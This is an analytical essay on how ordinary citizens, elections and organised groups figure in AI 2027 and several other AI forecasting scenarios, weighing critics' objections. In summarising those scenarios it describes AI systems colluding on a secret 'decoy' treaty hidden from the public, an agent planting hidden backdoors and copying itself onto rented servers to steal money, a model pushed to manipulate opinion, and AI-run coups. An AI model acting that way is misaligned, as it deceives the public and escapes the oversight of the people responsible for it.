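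The government's policy towards China doesn't change at first either. In December, China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a treaty, but neither side wants to be seen giving in, so they don't agree on one. In February Safer-3, by now better than human experts at nearly everything, sets out three strategies for the President: do nothing, race, or make a deal. He chooses to race, while populists in both political camps at home demand stricter controls on AI.

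### The 2028 campaign

The Vice President is trailing badly as he goes into the Super Tuesday primaries in March 2028. AI is the issue most on voters' minds, and most of them want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, up from −35% the previous July. The Vice President campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain creates a superintelligence that it believes is safe.

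Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the committee has to decide who may use it. Some members argue that the government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this would help the public as well as the government's chances in the election. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. The members support different candidates, and they agreed in November that all of them could read the logs of every conversation with the AIs, so nobody can get help in secret.

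The committee gives both major parties the same access. AI 2027 attributes this partly to some members' idealism and partly to an implicit threat of whistleblowing. Members expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee controlled who won.

The public influences this decision without doing anything, because officials anticipate its anger. If the members had believed that nobody would care, the idealists might still have prevailed, but the threat to leak would have lost its force. The decision also matters more than the cheques, because sole use of Safer-3 might have let one faction win the election regardless of what voters had wanted beforehand.

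But equal access doesn't make the election fair. In May the President announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. According to a note, the public doesn't know about these instructions. AI is the main issue of the campaign and the government has run the AI project, so anything that makes voters feel better about AI is likely to help the Vice President. His opponent's equally good speechwriter has to persuade voters who are consulting a superhuman system with secret orders to reassure them. AI 2027 doesn't connect the instructions with the polls. Another appendix recommends open rules for how AIs give advice, as a safeguard against a seizure of power, and the secret instructions break that principle.

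In July, DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly contacts Safer-4, the American superintelligence. It admits that it cares nothing for China and offers a bargain in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let the United States replace the Chinese government in return for a few more per cent of those resources. The two AIs then write what the scenario calls a "decoy" treaty for the public, which gives both countries nearly everything they want. To enforce the treaty, the countries will replace their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. The chips and Consensus-1 will also secretly enforce the real bargain.

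Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, but the Chinese government and the American public hear only about the decoy. Voters in 2028 are therefore wrong about what their government has agreed to, whereas voters in 1950 at least knew what kind of weapon Truman had approved, even if they didn't know what his scientific advisers thought of it.

AI 2027 attributes the two governments' acceptance of the treaty to public support for a deal, the AIs' case that each side could verify it, and general unease about the speed of change. A majority also favoured talks in the race ending, but the President refused. The difference this time is that the American AI has negotiated terms that let the United States win. The scenario doesn't list the election as a reason, though a popular treaty four months before the vote would clearly help a governing party that has been trailing.

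People in both countries celebrate the treaty, and the Vice President rises sharply in the polls, leading by five points by September. AI 2027 also attributes his rise to a slower arms build-up and the administration's release of more information, though that information can't have included the treaty's real terms.

At town halls that month, members of the public ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4. He gives no details, so voters may not learn that the committee includes the President and five to ten technology executives, some of them from OpenBrain. His opponent demands more information and argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, which mostly satisfies the public. He wins easily in November.

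### What each public act changes

The table covers the whole scenario, including the events before the committee's vote.

| When | What people do | What follows | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 protest in Washington over jobs | The Pentagon hires OpenBrain | No |
| Summer 2027 | Most disapprove of OpenBrain | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and keeps racing | Yes for the programmes, no for the race |
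| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo | The White House sets up the Oversight Committee | Probably brings it forward |
| October 2027 | The public and Congress react with fury | The White House publicly promises oversight | Probably makes it faster and more public |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's employees protest | The chief executive keeps his job | Yes |
| **Race ending** | | | |
| October 2027 | The same fury continues | The committee votes 6–4 to continue | No |
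| November 2027 | Most favour talks with China | The President refuses | No |
| December 2027 | A few warn about Agent-5 | Officials ignore them | No |
| **Slowdown ending** | | | |
| October 2027 | The same fury continues | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down | Possibly decisive |
| Late 2027 | The mood turns further against AI | Congress pays displaced workers | Probably |
| Early 2028 | Most want AI to stop | Candidates promise safety nets and toughness, and the project continues | Changes the promises only |
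| March 2028 | Officials expect anger over a rigged election | Both major parties get equal AI help | Probably, together with the members' idealism |
| July 2028 | Most favour a deal with China | The government accepts the treaty | Possibly, but the public doesn't know the real terms |
| September 2028 | Voters ask who controls the AIs | The committee keeps control | No |
| November 2028 | Voters elect the Vice President | He continues the same policy | Decides who is President |
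| About 2030 | Chinese citizens protest for democracy | An AI-run coup removes the Communist Party | Doubtful, since the AIs had planned it for years |

In AI 2027, the public gets money and promises more easily than it gets a say over AI. The main possible exception is the committee's vote to slow down, but the committee already had its own reasons to be afraid.

### Parties, Congress and the courts

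Most voters in March 2028 want AI to stop, but no candidate offers to stop it. The candidates all support help for people who lose their jobs and toughness towards OpenBrain's leaders, and they all promise some mixture of beating China and staying safe. Candidates can normally win primaries with positions that party leaders dislike, and the populists who were demanding controls in February look like natural challengers. AI 2027 covers the primaries in a few sentences and names no such challenger. Fear of China might explain why the candidates take such similar positions, but Mondale offered voters a nuclear freeze in 1984, during the Cold War, and they could turn him down. An independent who ran on stopping AI would also get no help from Safer-3, because the committee's offer covers only the two major parties.

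Congress does little after October 2027 except approve the payments. AI 2027 mentions no vote or hearing when the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. It doesn't mention the Senate approving the treaty either, though the 1963 test ban needed Senate approval. Presidents can avoid that vote by calling a treaty an executive agreement, but senators would have had good reason to demand one, and in hearings they could have asked what the AIs had actually negotiated. Voters also elect a new House and a third of the Senate in November 2028, but the scenario leaves out the results.

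The courts stay out of the takeover because the rival companies' leaders, who are best placed to sue, don't want to. According to a note, they bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under its new leadership. The story doesn't mention their shareholders, who would have good reason to object to the payments. The courts matter only once, when the committee considers how judges might react to a rigged election.

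### What was left for voters to decide

By election day, the government has merged the leading AI projects, opened special economic zones for robot factories, released a superhuman AI and accepted the treaty. Voters can only approve or disapprove of these decisions after the fact. An opposition victory would have undone little, because the two countries are already replacing their chips and Consensus-1 must put the treaty above any later order, including one from a new President.

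It was still undecided who would control the AIs. The opposition candidate would presumably have taken the President's seat on the committee and could have replaced many of the officials. He couldn't have changed the AIs' rules without the whole committee's consent. But *AI 2027* argues in an appendix that Congress would have real influence if the committee were divided, and almost none if all the AIs opposed it. A President who had promised congressional control would have divided the committee. So the election might have changed who controlled superintelligence, but voters knew too little about the committee to realize this.

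In the appendix, the committee may give up its power, perhaps after a member goes to the press, or keep it indefinitely. AI 2027 suggests that the main struggle would probably have taken place out of sight in 2028. It predicts that people with cheap, honest AI would eventually work out who runs the country and demand control back, and it describes withholding such AI from them as a way for the committee to subvert democracy. Its summary of how the slowdown ending succeeds mentions luck, "rude awakenings" and "virtuous people winning power struggles", but not elections.

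The order of events depends on when superintelligence arrives, which in AI 2027 is seven months before the vote. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median forecast for AGI. If AGI arrived then, voters in 2028 would choose the President who later has to decide whether to slow down, but they probably wouldn't have seen a leaked memo or heavy job losses that showed how much their choice mattered.

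## From 2025: the objection that the public is only a backdrop, and the replies

Critics began to object to the public's role in *AI 2027* soon after it came out in April 2025. Some thought the scenario left citizens out of decisions they should share in, while others expected real citizens to achieve even less than the ones in the story. The writers have answered some of these objections, mostly in replies on social media and under blog posts.

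### Nobody asks people what they want

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who helps design citizens' assemblies, pointed out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. She found the same assumption in two scenarios. In *AI 2027*, she writes, elites manage a catastrophe on the public's behalf. In *Europe 2031*, a June 2026 scenario about Europe's weakness in AI, the public is at best an audience for a plan that others have made. In both, "a small number of people make decisions for everyone else, without their input", and neither proposes a way to find out what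 ordinary people want from AI.

She is half right about *AI 2027*. The scenario does report some of what people want. Most voters in March 2028 want AI to stop, and majorities favour a deal with China in both endings. But nobody with power over the project has to act on those wishes. Some members of the Oversight Committee suggest asking Safer-3 which policies people want, but the discussion turns into an argument about who gets help with the election campaign.

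The writers reply to this kind of complaint that they were predicting, not recommending. History partly supports them. Seven members of Congress helped hide the atomic bomb, and three men advised Truman on the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting, so a forecast in which very few people decide is not far-fetched. Their reply answers anyone who thinks they approve of rule by committee, but it is no defense if their prediction about the public is inaccurate.

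Landemore also proposes a remedy, which would start with the AI companies because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. The chatbots would ask people what AI should do for them and what it should never do, and within months the answers would yield draft principles. People from many countries would then debate the draft online. Finally, citizens' assemblies and referendums in each country would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the text. If AI moved too fast for the slower stages, there would at least be a draft. She admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have biases. The principles would have no legal force. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break every day, though doing so does some damage to their reputations.

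Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, agrees with her diagnosis ("Quite so") but thinks the remedy falls far short. He objects to asking the AI companies to run it, and says AI is only one of many issues people should have a real say in. To him the question is whether AI could help make society more democratic in general. He also suspects that most people wouldn't see much difference between a society ruled by AI and one ruled by out-of-touch rich people.

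That last remark is too quick, given that the AI in the race ending kills almost everyone. His doubt about the companies is better founded, and Landemore's own examples support it, since the consultations she describes seem to have gone well but changed hardly anything. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on AI and democracy, drew up principles with about 1,000 ordinary Americans. A model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Anthropic still left the public out when it wrote a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, relying on a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to prototype ways of gathering public views, and by her account little came of it.

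In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han, the political scientist Henry Farrell criticises OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals on how the public might settle questions such as when an AI should criticise public figures. Farrell says AI companies find such questions a nuisance and would happily hand them over. The call left out who decides on the release of a new model and who gets the money, and OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding. He argues that a random sample of citizens shows what the public thinks, but nobody has authorised its members to act for others, and the group has usually dissolved before other people can complain about its conclusions.

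Landemore could answer that her last stage calls for governments to grant official standing and commit to acting on the results. Farrell's criticism therefore applies mainly to the stages the companies would run, but those are the only ones fast enough for *AI 2027*'s timetable.

### Does a forecast discourage people from acting?

Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project who now studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objected to *AI 2027* shortly after it appeared, writing that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In a conversation for Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that because the writers stress their record as forecasters and tell a smooth story, readers who haven't thought much about AI may come to believe that its events are almost inevitable. People who think the future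 will simply happen to them, she argued, have less reason to try to change it. She would rather the writers had marked the points where somebody could have chosen differently.

She disliked the one such point the scenario marks. She said that if a 6–4 vote one way leads to extinction and a 6–4 vote the other way leads to the stars, then "it's just these two random people who determine the fate of the universe".

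By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her online that the writers didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said they would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading by default. He also said there are "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than getting a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought he underestimated his influence and asked why he hadn't waited to publish everything together.

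Kokotajlo wants to reach the public, though his story gives them little power, and Huang worries about how the story will affect them. Who is right depends on how readers react, and neither has much evidence. Huang mentioned one friend, who works in AI safety and found the scenario depressing. Her host brought up the theory that confident forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of Clinton's supporters from voting, but conceded that nobody would admit to it afterwards. The host also thought a reader of *AI 2027* might just as naturally get scared and write to Congress.

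Earlier campaigns suggest that fear alone does not make people passive. Alarm about fallout sustained the campaign against nuclear tests, and fear of an accident drew crowds to meetings about the Sentinel missile bases. These cases also count against Landemore, who calls doom a terrible way to organise people and thinks only a positive story will move them. But those campaigners could demand a test ban or oppose a missile site, whereas *AI 2027* frightens its readers without giving them anything comparable to act on.

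Huang's objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. A frightening forecast need not discourage anyone, but this one leaves out decisions that the public could have influenced. Congressional elections take place in November 2026, and Congress presumably votes on the money for job training. The scenario covers neither, and it branches at a meeting that no member of the public attends.

### Too lucky and too calm

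Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the opposite criticism. He thinks the race ending is close to the truth and that the public would do less to prevent it than *AI 2027* supposes. His review, in which he finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending, gives his own opinion and not the institute's.

Harms distrusts stories in which a country suddenly becomes alarmed about AI. He says even the release of ChatGPT mostly persuaded people that AI was probably important, and few of them thought through what that meant. He expects that by the summer of 2027 most people will have found a clever reason why AI will never be any good, or why it won't change anything if it is. He expects respected commentators to call the newspaper hyperbolic when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, OpenBrain's public relations staff to agree with them,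 and Trump to do something that takes over the news. Each alarm would be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore it. In a reply to a reader, he offered an even-money bet that Congress would pass no law seriously addressing extinction risk from AI in the next 30 months, or until about October 2027.

Harms misreads the poll in which 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country. He takes it to show that the vast majority still don't take AI seriously, but someone who answers "inflation" may also be very afraid of AI.

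His doubt that OpenBrain would be unpopular deserves more attention. He expects AI companies to be better at public relations than the scenario assumes, and he expects many people to regard an AI as a good friend or romantic partner by 2028. With superhuman persuasion as well, he thinks most people would like the company and see AI more as a solution than a problem. Public opinion might well influence officials in that case, but it would push them to carry on.

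Huang and Harms disagree most sharply about cooperation. Huang thinks the writers underrate it. Their summary of the slowdown involves luck and virtuous people winning power struggles, which Huang contrasts with climate policy, where agreements between countries are central. Harms thinks they overrate it. He expects that if either America or China stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. He thinks only a global moratorium would work, and that one would be extremely hard to achieve. The 1963 test ban supports both views a little, because two enemies reached an agreement, but it covered only the tests they could check from a distance.

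Harms also finds the 2028 election suspiciously free of partisanship, which he says "smells like hopium", slang for comforting self-deception. If the government controlled AI and things were going at all well, he would expect Trump to seek a third term and a huge political split to follow. Whatever one thinks of the third term, his general point is hard to answer, because the United States is deeply divided and yet the scenario's main candidates agree on nearly everything about the campaign's most important issue. Kokotajlo's 2021 story overestimated polarisation, which may have made the writers wary of predicting partisan conflict.

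### Organised groups

Parties are one example of the organizations that the scenario mostly lacks. Farrell and Han argue more broadly that people usually take part in politics through parties, unions, churches and movements, which last long enough to bargain, lose, and come back, and rarely as separate individuals with opinions. The two were writing about AI and democracy in general, not about scenarios, but their argument bears directly on *AI 2027*, where the public appears mainly as a percentage. The White House can learn something from an approval rating of −35%, but an organized group can also negotiate, or threaten to withdraw its support from a senator to get a hearing.

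Huang similarly complained that the story treats the public as "one unitary mass". This is an overstatement, as she admitted at once, because the slowdown ending has populists in both political camps, activists who want a basic income and others who want companies to publish their models. But none of these groups has a leader or an organisation, and none keeps pressing the same demand from one month to the next. The exception is OpenBrain's workforce, which protests together and saves the chief executive's job.

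By contrast, the earlier campaigns for civilian control of atomic energy, against nuclear tests and against Total Information Awareness all relied on organisations that could keep pressing their demands after the first alarm.

The writers could reply that organising takes time, and Farrell and Han's own material supports them. One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to American patients. Doctors, patients and donor families took ten years to agree on it, far longer than anyone expected. Nobody could build a movement from nothing between January and October 2027. But unions, churches, state parties and campaigns for AI safety already exist, and a union whose members fear for their jobs would not need ten years to respond to Agent-3-mini. The writers can't defend the scenario by saying it was only meant as a prediction, because the objection is that it predicts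 badly. This criticism seems to me the hardest to dismiss.

### Who had a seat in the exercises

The public's small role in the scenario may come partly from the tabletop exercises that informed it. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one that a member of the *AI 2027* team ran. About a dozen people took part. Two played the President and his chief of staff, and one played the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll decided that his character would put its own survival above the good of humanity. Each half-hour round represented a few months.

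He writes that every player's character had influence over AI development, and he mentions nobody who played voters, unions or protesters. The team's own description, in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, gives the President, China and the head of an AI company as example roles.

If the organisers assign seats according to who has influence, the game cannot show that the public has none. The President's player may think about voters, and a facilitator may announce that people are angry, but the players only hear about this anger as news, much as approval ratings are reported in the scenario. The pace also matters, because the sixteen months in which residents got the Sentinel bases moved would take up only about five rounds, and the President's player could act decisively in each.

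Other groups set up their games in the same way. Academics have run a game called Intelligence Rising since 2019, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that its players are government leaders and company executives. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players form a committee of the National Security Council and advise the President on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This setup is sensible for preparing officials for a crisis, but it is a poor way to find out whether citizens could prevent one.

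The method is probably not the whole explanation. Adler's session took place after *AI 2027* came out, so the 25 or so earlier exercises may have included other roles. Kokotajlo had also already described a public that gets little from its government in 2021, when he was simply imagining one year after another.

Including campaigners in an exercise doesn't guarantee that they win, either. *AGI animals wargame* describes a version of the *AI 2027* exercise that 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. Some played governments and AI companies, and others played advocates, funders and the media. Mass mobilisation struggled because governments cracked down on it, and officials facing a risk of war cared more about preventing unrest than about animals. This was a single session about a cause with less public support than jobs or survival, and the people playing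 governments chose the crackdowns. Still, it raises the possibility that governments worried about the public will respond with force, which *AI 2027* leaves out. In that scenario, the White House placates angry citizens with job training.

The *AI 2027* team hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version, with AI models taking the other roles. If the roles stay as they are, ordinary people will learn about the arrival of AGI by pretending to be a president or a chief executive. They may come away understanding why the President's choice is hard but still not know any better what they could do themselves.

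### Secrecy, campaigning and other people's scenarios

The writers' best explanation for the public's passivity is that people can't act on information they don't have. In the story, the backlash comes only after the leak. The writers also advocate openness, and *AI Futures blogging and AMA*, Scott Alexander's list of the team's later writing, includes a post by Kokotajlo on transparency.

This explains the months from January to September 2027 well. If OpenBrain had published its findings about Agent-2 in January, people would have had most of a year to respond instead of two months. It explains the periods before and after less well. People openly fear losing their jobs in late 2026, but their protest changes no decision. After October everyone knows about Agent-4, yet in the race ending the committee votes to continue and the President turns down talks that most Americans support. Transparency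 would give citizens time to respond, but somebody would still have to organise them.

Kokotajlo leaves campaigning to others, and readers have pressed him on this on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He told them that the group's first priority is to be correct, its second is to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and reaching powerful people is "maybe third". One reader said that someone who really expected AGI so soon would found an advocacy organisation, get followers to call Congress and perhaps start a TikTok channel. Kokotajlo answered that his skill is in thinking about the future, that others are already campaigning and would probably do it better, and that TikTok seemed to him "lowbrow" and to have the wrong audience.

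That is a reasonable view of how a small research group should spend its time, though dismissing TikTok seems inconsistent with wanting a wide audience. But if other people are already campaigning, an accurate forecast should include them.

In the comments on another AI Futures Project post, which advises readers on what they can do, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI suggested adding activism. The volunteer, who runs a local chapter and lobbies officials by phone and email alongside an ordinary job, says that a congressional office credited this lobbying with making it more aware of AI risk. Another reader objected that activism over the past 20 years has done harm at least as often as good. The volunteer's story is modest evidence that activism works, since congressional staff have good reason to be polite to constituents, and awareness of a risk may not lead to a vote on it.

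The writers also invited people to respond with scenarios of their own, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. Alexander said he wanted the story to be concrete enough for readers to reject it and write their own. Taylor Lunt, who found the scenario "way off", quotes that remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and offers an alternative. The invitation is a good answer to the charge that the writers want everyone to accept one future, but it doesn't by itself improve the public's part in the scenarios. *Europe 2031* names *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, and Landemore found the same assumption in both. Frederike Kaltheuner notes that *Europe 2031* calls for looser labour protections while "bringing a deeply skeptical public along for the hard choices", so ordinary people would bear part of the burden of a plan they hadn't written.

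The recommendations that Kokotajlo promised Huang took longer. In October 2025, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* announced that the group's next big project would show roughly how the American government should act, and argued that writing a plausible story around a policy exposes its weak points. Kokotajlo added in the comments that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor goes against its own incentives. A reader replied that a scenario also settles, without saying so, who gets to decide and who can override them. In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten decides, and for most of the story nobody can override it. A scenario that recommends a course of action has to defend those choices, which will be difficult under Kokotajlo's test unless voters count among the President's incentives.

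## 2025 and 2026: scenarios that give citizens a different part

Three other groups wrote scenarios in which fear of voters, local resistance or an election changes what leaders do about AI. All three wanted to influence policy, which limits how far their scenarios count as forecasts.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote *The future of AI* alongside *AI 2027*, exchanged feedback with the *AI 2027* writers, and stopped adding new events in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out. *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings, that policymakers can use to test their plans. One of its four authors, Daan Juijn, later wrote *Europe 2031* with six others, who call it "disciplined imagination" and hope to push European governments to act. *Imagine*, by the American policy group New Consensus, is a short story that promotes the group's economic programme, the Mission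 for America. On its website, the group tells progressives that the programme can help them win power in 2028, so the story was likely to end in victory.

### Protests that fail and alarm that works

People protest or organise in all five of CFG's scenarios, with very different results. In "Arms race", the American government starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies in 2026, and only 200 people know about it. When China steals one company's models the next year, officials hide the theft. Both countries' projects eventually become an open secret, and people in several countries protest to demand transparency, with "little effect". Congress holds hearings, but officials and chief executives reveal almost nothing.

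In "Diplomacy", the company FrontierAI releases an AI agent called Nova in September 2027. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve security, Nova had planted hidden entry points in the company's systems. After the release, a user tells Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency, and it uses one of these entry points to copy itself onto rented servers. The copies steal about $140,000 before FrontierAI and the government shut them down.

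Journalists uncover the details, and the public is stunned. The President follows his "political instincts" and asks American companies to pause releases. Early in 2028 governments meet in Washington, agree to pool money for safety research and start planning a global monitoring agency. By mid-2028 the companies are working on more capable models again.

Without the public alarm, officials could have treated the theft as an ordinary fraud, since $140,000 is a trivial sum. They had already overlooked a similar warning in 2026, when another company reported that one of its models had nearly copied itself out of the company's control. CFG explains that this finding was too hard to grasp to hold policymakers' attention. So the public probably changed the President's decision, but only for a few months.

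CFG doesn't show how public alarm turns into policy. It left public backlash out of its core variables, but its "Diplomacy" scenario assumes that "public concern drives government action" and that the pressure arrives "just as governments become more receptive to formal international coordination". Because CFG assumed both, the scenario isn't evidence that alarm leads to cooperation. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by the *AI 2027* writers, also takes public support as a premise.

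The public matters less later in the scenario. After the Nova incident, millions of people become "AI-refusers", who avoid the technology and support businesses that promise human-only service, and they begin to influence debates in Europe. But the main agreement, in which the United States and China stop the release of more capable models in 2029, follows another company's warning that its newest model could help terrorists make a bioweapon. The two presidents would have received that warning even without the refusers, and their agreement lets companies keep developing such models in private.

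Elections play little part in the scenarios. "Diplomacy" covers the period of the 2028 American presidential campaign without mentioning it. In one ending, a chief executive lobbies a "newly inaugurated" President in July 2031, though inaugurations fall in January 2029 and January 2033. This small slip suggests that nobody was working out what candidates would promise, even in the scenario that relies most on public concern.

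### Leaders who expect a backlash

In *Europe 2031*, voters influence the most important decision before they have done anything. In August 2026 the German chancellor, the French president and the president of the European Commission realise that Europe has fallen dangerously behind. Their technical advisers want to exempt data-centre builders from almost all regulation. Their political advisers reply that people don't like AI and that governments might not survive the backlash.

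The leaders choose a milder plan that gives more money to European AI and requires critical public services to use only European AI and cloud software by 2032. The plan is popular, but it leaves Europe dependent on American models. By March 2031 six national leaders are in Washington, choosing between submission to the United States, alignment with China and isolation.

The leaders would probably have been bolder if they hadn't feared the voters, but they had other reasons for caution. In the epilogue, Caroline Dubois, a Commission official and the main character, says that giving American companies special treatment was too humiliating for any politician to propose. She also concedes that bold leaders might have lost office to populists who would have undone their work. The story has no poll or protest at this point, so the leaders are reacting only to their advisers' guess about what voters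 would do.

Public pressure may help save humanity in *AI 2027*, but here the expectation of it helps ruin Europe. Caroline concludes that her side should have given people "a picture of why they might want this stuff to happen". This partly concedes Landemore's complaint about the scenario, although Caroline wants to persuade the public and Landemore wants to consult it.

*Europe 2031* also has the anti-AI candidates that *AI 2027* lacks. American unemployment begins to rise faster in August 2028. In the primaries, populists on the left and right call for a halt to data centre construction, protection for workers and a ban on AI in schools. Candidates closer to the centre reach the general election, helped by their ties to the industry. The new President is as determined to beat China as the previous one and offers only "duct-tape solutions" to calm people down.

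The European elections are harder to follow. In November 2028 a party with the slogan "Stop the machines, save German jobs" leads the polls for the next German election, but the story never gives the result. By late 2030 populists lead in most EU countries, and the story doesn't describe what they do in office. It also skips the French presidential election due in April 2027, seven months after the leaders announce their plan, though that was the vote the French president's advisers had most reason to worry about.

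Americans who object to new factories have more effect, though not the one they wanted. In 2030 Atlas, the leading American AI company, wants to build robots on a vast scale, but residents resist new plants and state politicians side with them. This opposition, along with energy shortages and slow construction in the United States, leads Atlas to buy struggling European manufacturers, beginning with Germany's largest carmaker.

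The American government also calms its own citizens with job guarantees and cash. In March 2031 it offers Europeans money, perhaps €100 each per year at first, in return for control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. The three leaders who receive the offer hide it from the rest of the EU because they fear pressure to accept. When they decline, Washington publishes the offer, presumably because it expects European opinion to matter. The story doesn't say what ordinary Europeans think of the money.

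### An outsider wins the presidency

*Imagine* is the only scenario in which citizens take power. Layoffs are steady through 2026 and 2027, then reach several hundred thousand in most months of 2028. People who have lost their jobs stop spending, so other people lose their jobs. The AI companies can't repay their debts because free models do the same work, and the banks that lent to them fail too.

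Kate Park, an engineer whom General Motors has just laid off, gives a local news crew an angry two-minute speech that gets 100 million views in two days. She spends two years meeting union leaders, factory managers, mayors and workers, runs as an independent and wins on 7 November 2028. She then announces that the failed banks will become public banks and that a public service will take over the AI companies' data centres and models.

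Without Park's movement, the government would presumably have bailed out the banks, while creditors or foreign rivals took the AI companies' assets. Unlike the public in *AI 2027*, her supporters have a leader, a programme and organisations that can bargain. For example, she gets the car workers' union and General Motors to discuss commitments in public. Her supporters also have time. If she toured the country for two years before the election, she started in late 2026, when layoffs were still "containable".

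The voters in *Imagine* owe much of their victory to the bankruptcies, which they didn't cause. In *Europe 2031* the AI industry helps to keep populists out of the general election, but in *Imagine* Park's opponents in the industry are going broke by late 2028. No one in *Imagine* argues that America must build superintelligence before China does, either. The story ends before Congress votes on Park's programme. She holds stadium rallies and recruits challengers to members who oppose her, but those challengers would normally have to wait until the November 2030 election. Taking over the AI companies would probably also need money from Congress.

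### How much the public changes

The first five rows come from CFG's scenarios, the next three from *Europe 2031* and the last from *Imagine*.

| Scenario or event | Job loss | What people do | Route of influence | Different without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, second ending | Not central | Protest in early 2028 over AI-driven crime | Protest | Unclear: governments ban large open models, but the crime alone might have led to that |
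| Big AI, second ending | US unemployment edges up by 2028 | Protest over jobs and inequality | Protest | No |
| Diplomacy | Visible across the economy by early 2029 | React with alarm to Nova | Votes, through the President's instincts | Probably: no pause in releases |
| Arms race | Junior programmers from late 2026 | Demand transparency | Protest | No |
| Take-off | Most desk jobs open to automation from 2028 | Protest after a terrorist attack with an engineered virus | Protest | Probably not: the attack was reason enough for new controls on laboratories |
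| European plan, September 2026 | Little yet | Nothing, but leaders expect a backlash | Votes, through anticipation | Probably: a bolder plan |
| US election, November 2028 | Rising faster since August | Back populists in the primaries | Votes | Little: gestures only |
| Robot factories, 2030 | Severe for European graduates | Resist new American plants | Local refusal | Partly: Atlas turns to Europe |
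| Park's election, November 2028 | Several hundred thousand in most months | Build a movement and elect its leader | Votes | Yes, but Congress has yet to decide |

### Time and visible harm

*Europe 2031* gives the public more time than *AI 2027* does. In November 2028, its AI companies improve their algorithms a little more than twice as fast as people could alone, compared with about 50 times as fast in *AI 2027* in September 2027. *Europe 2031* attributes the slower pace to companies not getting enough chips, partly because ASML can make only about 85 of its most advanced machines a year. *Imagine* contains no superintelligence.

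Slower AI also makes the harm harder to see. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* asked participants to work through a slow and a fast version of 2030. In the slow version, people still have jobs but work fewer hours than they would like or have less steady earnings, so they have no obvious event to protest about. In *Europe 2031*, warnings of mass unemployment have still not come true in January 2028, and a prime minister boasts of a productivity boom. Labour law then hides the damage for about eighteen months because firms can't easily dismiss staff, and some employees let AI do their work while they take long lunches or go gardening. The harm becomes obvious in early 2030, when companies have almost stopped hiring graduates and Europe has little left to bargain with.

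CFG's scenario avoids the problem by including a single accident, and New Consensus's by including a slump. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that something like this will happen anyway, because job losses and other disruptions will affect voters personally and the pressure will end today's lack of regulation. This is a reason to expect anger, but the President in *Europe 2031* faces that anger and keeps racing.

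The slump is in dispute. In February 2026 James van Geelen, who runs Citrini Research, and the entrepreneur Alap Shah described a similar collapse in an essay set in June 2028, which they called a scenario, not a prediction. In the essay, unemployment reaches 10.2%, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a crypto opportunity*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the essay gripped Wall Street and that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, dismissed it as ignorant of basic macroeconomics. New Consensus relies on much the same chain of lost wages and falling demand, so it would have to answer the same criticism.

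### A leader, and a state that needs workers

New Consensus calls Park's campaign "an accident", and the story doesn't explain why someone like her would appear. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* argues that many Trump voters are looking elsewhere and that 2028 will be the opening for a new politics. That could help a candidate of either main party as easily as an independent. When American employers were also cutting several hundred thousand jobs a month in the autumn of 2008, voters turned to the other major party.

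*Imagine* mentions Volodymyr Zelensky, the actor who became president of Ukraine, as a precedent. But he needed only a majority of the national vote. An American independent needs a majority of the electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the statewide winner. If no candidate gets a majority, the House of Representatives chooses the president. Ross Perot won 19% of the vote in 1992 and carried no state.

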